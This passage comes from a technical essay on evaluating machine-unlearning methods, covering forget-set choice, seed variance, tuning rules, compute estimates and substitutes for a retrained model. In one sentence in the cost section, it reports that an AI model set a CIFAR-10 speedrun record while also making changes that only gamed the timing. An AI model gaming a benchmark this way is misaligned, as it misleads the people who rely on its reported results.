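Ten seeds are enough for some methods but not for others. Given the average variances that Lanyon and colleagues measured for class forgetting, ten original models with one run each would give a 95% confidence interval for forget accuracy about 2.4 points wide for Bad Teacher and about 26 points wide for Selective Synaptic Dampening. Measuring test accuracy would not reveal this variation, because test accuracy hardly varies between seeds. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) puts its typical standard deviation on CIFAR-10 at 0.14 points.

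Small differences can also grow during unlearning. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* repeated its experiments with four random seeds on a small Qwen language model. The results agreed closely for the first few unlearning steps and then spread apart.

### Choosing the forget sets

The protocol needs to test forgetting on random examples, highly memorised examples and a whole class. The random set resembles a routine deletion request, while the memorised set exposes failures like those that Zhao and colleagues found. Results on the whole class belong in a separate table, since a method can pass that test by suppressing a single output.

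The experimenter can find the memorised images by averaging a network's confidence in each image's label over the epochs of training. This average takes less compute than memorisation scores, and Zhao and colleagues tested it as a substitute for them. It should come from a separate training run, so that the quirks of one original network don't affect which images count as hard.

A forget set described as "worst-case" isn't necessarily highly memorised. *Challenging Forgets* (2024) compares random and worst-case sets on a ResNet-50. One of its methods, which fine-tunes only the network's last layers, left forget accuracy at almost 100% on both sets. On the random set, that was 5.6 points above the retrained model's accuracy. On the worst-case set, the retrained model also classified every image correctly, so the gap was zero. A test based only on accuracy would therefore be easier to pass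 on the worst-case set.

Interpreting each score requires two controls. One is the do-nothing baseline, which is the original model's score without any unlearning. The other comes from comparing the retrained models with one another, which gives the score that perfect unlearning would get.

### Tuning and scoring the methods

A fair test would give every method the same number of tuning trials at every checkpoint, because published settings may not suit the new networks. Cadet and colleagues also gave every method the same number of trials.

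Methods should be tuned on a different original model and different forget sets from those used to test them. *Erase at the Core* (2026) instead started every method from the same original model and chose the settings with the best combined score under its own evaluation protocol. Those settings may suit that model and those forget sets better than they suit the next unlearning request.

A developer should also be able to follow the tuning rule without a retrained model. For a random forget set, the developer can tune the unlearning method so that a membership attack does no better than guessing and validation accuracy stays high. Guessing-level attack accuracy is the wrong target for highly memorised images, because a retrained model does worse on them than on ordinary unseen images. An attack could therefore tell the two groups apart even after perfect unlearning.

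A method has to be retuned whenever its code changes. When Lanyon and colleagues corrected an error in the public code for Selective Synaptic Dampening but kept the old settings, the standard deviation of the method's forget accuracy rose from about 0.4 points to 21.

The final scores should include the accuracies, the running time and the results of a membership attack that examines each forgotten and retained image separately. A test that needs less computation may be enough to rank the methods, since Triantafillou and colleagues found that the order of the leading competition entries stayed stable under several variations of their evaluation.

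A paper that follows this protocol would report:

- the recipe, the stopping rule, and the four training figures for every checkpoint and retrained model
- the gap for each forget set before and after unlearning, with the spread over training seeds and the number of seeds on which the method failed
- the range of settings searched, the number of trials, the rule for choosing among them and the settings chosen
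- whether each method had access to the retain set
- the time spent on training, tuning and unlearning, and the hardware
- the code, the seeds and the list of images in each forget set.

### Published recommendations

Grimes, Abidi and colleagues (*Gone but Not Forgotten*, 2024) want tests to report the worst results for individuals as well as averages, because a good average does not help a person whose own data remains exposed. They consider the strongest per-example attack impractical and estimate that it takes over 2.5 million unlearning runs per method, although Hayes and colleagues needed only 10,240.

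Their alternative is an offline attack, which compares the unlearned model's output for an image with outputs from networks that never trained on that image. It requires only one unlearning run, and it is weaker than the full attack but much stronger than the usual ones. In the protocol here, the ten retrained models for each forget set could serve as the comparison networks, though ten is few for estimating a distribution.

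Grimes and colleagues also recommend testing for *update leakage*. Someone who kept the original model's outputs can compare them with the new model's. A large change on one image suggests that it was deleted. Retraining is also vulnerable to this attack, so the retrained model is not the best possible result on this test. In their first tests, some unlearning methods leaked less than retraining.

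Their third recommendation is to repeat the deletion. They had a ResNet-18 unlearn 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set per round for about 40 rounds. Bad Teacher's accuracy soon fell to the level of random guessing, while other methods maintained or improved their test accuracy. Repetition is also relevant to the effect of training, because from the second round onwards a method starts from a network that has already undergone unlearning instead of a well-fitted original.

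Grimes and colleagues included a do-nothing control in their experiment and gave each method 100 tuning trials. But they don't recommend how thoroughly to train the original model, and they trained theirs for only 30 epochs.

*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) used thoroughly trained networks. The retrained ResNet-18s correctly classified all of their CIFAR-10 training images and 94.3% of the test images. Each method ran 27 times, three times on each of three forget sets for each of three original models. The dissertation also reports results with and without access to the retain set separately, since a company may no longer have that data or the right to use it.

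The table shows results for forgetting a random 10% of the images. AMUN, the dissertation's own method, slightly alters copies of the forgotten images so that the model misclassifies them, then fine-tunes the model on those copies with the wrong labels. The average gap again covers three accuracies and a membership score.

| Method | Forget accuracy, with retain set | Forget accuracy, without | Average gap, with retain set | Average gap, without |
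|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMUN | 95.5% | 94.3% | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| SalUn | 96.3% | 100% | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| Random relabelling | 95.5% | 100% | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 98.9% | 4.8% | 4.3 | 68.5 |

The retrained model's forget accuracy was 94.5%. The dissertation doesn't report a result for leaving the model unchanged, but its other figures imply an average gap of about 4.9. SalUn and random relabelling were therefore barely better than the unchanged model when used without the retain set. A single table mixing results with and without the retain set would have hidden this.

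The 27 runs are also less informative than they seem, because they started from only three original models. If the variance between original models equals the variance between runs from the same model, and the forget sets make no difference, ten runs on ten original models would give a more precise average than the 27 runs. The standard error would be about 0.45 times the standard deviation between original models, compared with 0.61 times for the 27 runs.

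### The cost of one study

Training this many networks in full is now practical for CIFAR-10, though researchers sometimes object that it takes too much compute. Jordan's code page, *cifar10 airbench*, lists a time of seven minutes for standard ResNet-18 training to reach 96% accuracy on one A100, a graphics card common in data centres.

The estimate in the table is for a study that compares ten methods at three checkpoints, on three forget sets, with ten training seeds. It assumes that an unlearning run takes a tenth of the training time and that each method gets 100 tuning trials per checkpoint and forget set. It excludes scoring time.

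| Task | Runs | Time per run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the original models | 10 | 7 min | 1.2 hours |
| Training the retrained models | 30 | 7 min | 3.5 hours |
| Training separate models for tuning | 4 | 7 min | 0.5 hours |
| Tuning | 9,000 | 42 s | 105 hours |
| Final unlearning runs | 900 | 42 s | 10.5 hours |
| All tasks | | | about 121 hours |

The whole study would take about five days on one card, with training accounting for only 4% of that. If every checkpoint had its own full-length run, training would still take only about 15 hours, an eighth of the new total. Most of the time goes to tuning, which a study needs however briefly it trains its networks. Cadet and colleagues produced 5,580 unlearned models for each combination of dataset and architecture, and 50,220 in all, so work on this scale is possible. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026)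 has already combined thorough training with repetition, training its image networks for 182 epochs and averaging its results over ten seeds.

One unlearning run per original model is a sensible choice here. According to Lanyon and colleagues, the best number of runs per original model is

$$J = \left\lceil \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{train}}} \cdot \frac{c_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{unlearn}}}}\; \right\rceil,$$

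where $c_{\text{train}}$ and $c_{\text{unlearn}}$ are the costs of training and unlearning, and the brackets mean rounding up. Each seed needs four training runs, which take 28 minutes and serve all the methods. The 90 unlearning runs on that seed take 63 minutes. If the two variances are equal, the square root is 0.67, so $J = 1$.

Testing repeated deletion, with ten successive requests for every method and seed at one checkpoint, would add 1,000 runs, or only about 12 hours.

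The full per-example attack takes far longer. Training 256 networks takes 30 hours, but 10,240 unlearning runs take about 119 hours for each method at each checkpoint. The same code page lists a network that reaches 96% in 27.3 seconds, and AI agents have since cut this kind of recipe to about 25 seconds, according to *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026). Training each network in 27.3 seconds would cut the unlearning runs from 119 hours to about eight, if unlearning still took a tenth of the training time.

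Reaching 94% takes even less time. In 2024, Jordan's recipe did it in 3.29 seconds. The research group Fulcrum reports in *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* that the AI model Claude Fable 5 lowered the record from 1.98 to 1.83 seconds, not counting changes that only gamed the timing.

These fast networks are accurate but are a poor test of the vanishing-gradient hypothesis, because Jordan trains them with *label smoothing*, which sets the target probability at 0.82 for the correct class and 0.02 for each of the other nine. A network that fits these targets exactly still has an error vector of length 0.19 against the ordinary label, about 1,800 times longer than if it gave the correct class a probability of 0.9999. The 94% accuracy also depends on averaging predictions over six shifted or mirrored copies of each test image, and it falls to 93.2% without averaging. Experimenters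 could use the fast recipe for the computationally demanding attack and the standard recipe for comparing checkpoints.

### When nobody can retrain the model

A company that can afford to train a large language model only once has no retrained model to compare against. One substitute is a smaller model of the same design, which experimenters can train and retrain in full. But size affects unlearning, as Alon and Dar found for image networks and Krishnan and colleagues found for language models. Testing a series of sizes gives better evidence than testing a single small model, because it shows whether a result strengthens or fades as models grow. The small models should also fit the data as well as the large one does, since a small model can fit much less closely after the same number of epochs.

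A second substitute is to plant data before training, as Wei and colleagues did for Hubble. Suppose a developer writes 1,000 invented records, adds a random half of them to the training data and later tries to unlearn that half. A model that had trained on neither half would treat the two alike on average, so any difference that remains after unlearning is an estimate of the influence left behind. With 500 records in each half and a yes-or-no score that is right about half the time, the standard error is

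$$0.5\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{500}} \approx 3.2 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The developer should also check whether performance on the unused half falls during unlearning. If performance on both halves falls together, the difference disappears even though the method has damaged the model. Planted records have to resemble real ones and appear in varying numbers of copies, since results for random strings or heavily repeated text may not carry over to real records. This test can't be used on a model that has already finished training.

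The remaining option is a measure that needs no retrained model, like the one Spartalis and colleagues used for LoTUS. Zhang and colleagues propose another, based on the features of a group of forgotten images. They split the group in half, pair the images at random and compute the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is the numerator of the CKA formula divided by $(n-1)^2$, where $n$ is the number of pairs. They repeat this for 200 random pairings. If the scores look more like those of unseen images than those of retained images, the group counts as forgotten.

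On a CIFAR-10 network with over 99.9% training accuracy, the measure classed 87% of the groups as forgotten for the retrained model, 84% for random relabelling, 52% for SalUn and 3% for Unrolling. Unrolling also left accuracy on the forget set at 99.2%, compared with 93.3% for the retrained model. *MUBox* also found that Unrolling failed at random-sample forgetting.

What the measure detects is less clear. Zhang and colleagues argue that training on a group makes its two halves statistically dependent. Their proof removes three of four terms on the grounds that the images in the two halves are independent draws, but the same reasoning removes the fourth term as well. The average over all random pairings is in fact

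$$\mathbb{E}[\text{HSIC}] = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\tilde K)\operatorname{tr}(\tilde L)}{(n-1)^3},$$

where $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ are the centred similarity tables of the two halves and tr is the sum of a table's diagonal entries. Each trace measures how widely the features in one half are spread, so the average contains no information about dependence between the halves. A method that merely changes this spread could pass. That may be why random relabelling did so well despite a forget accuracy of 98.6%, more than five points above the retrained model's. Zhang and colleagues themselves warn that the measure may pick up general damage to a model.

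The measure also works poorly on lightly trained networks. The researchers tested how well it separated retained groups from groups that a retrained ResNet-18 had never seen, using the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect answers. The score was 0.69 after 10% of training, 0.61 after 20%, 0.72 after 40% and 0.95 after 80%. With equal numbers of both kinds of group, calling every group "training data" would score 0.67. The measure therefore can't compare early and late checkpoints. It needs reliable samples of retained and unseen images, and with one random choice of these samples it failed even on a retrained model.

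### When a lightly trained model is the right test

A lightly trained model is the right one to test if the deployed model is lightly trained too. Developers often stop training when accuracy on held-out data stops improving, and language models may see most of their pre-training text only once. Networks trained on large datasets such as ImageNet may also never fit all their data. Testing an unlearning method for such models on a network with 100% training accuracy would exaggerate how much they memorise and how far their gradients shrink.

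Developers may also stop training early to make later deletions easier, which the results of Goel and colleagues support. A fair test should then compare brief training followed by unlearning with full training followed by unlearning. It should count both the accuracy lost by stopping early and the errors left after unlearning.

A test on a lightly trained model needs a larger forget set, because the gap between the original and retrained models is smaller. For a language model trained in a single pass, the forget set should include texts that occur many times in the data, since the Hubble models barely memorised text they saw only once. If the do-nothing baseline passes even a strong per-example attack, the model needed little or no unlearning for those examples. This is useful to the developer, but it is not evidence that the unlearning method works.
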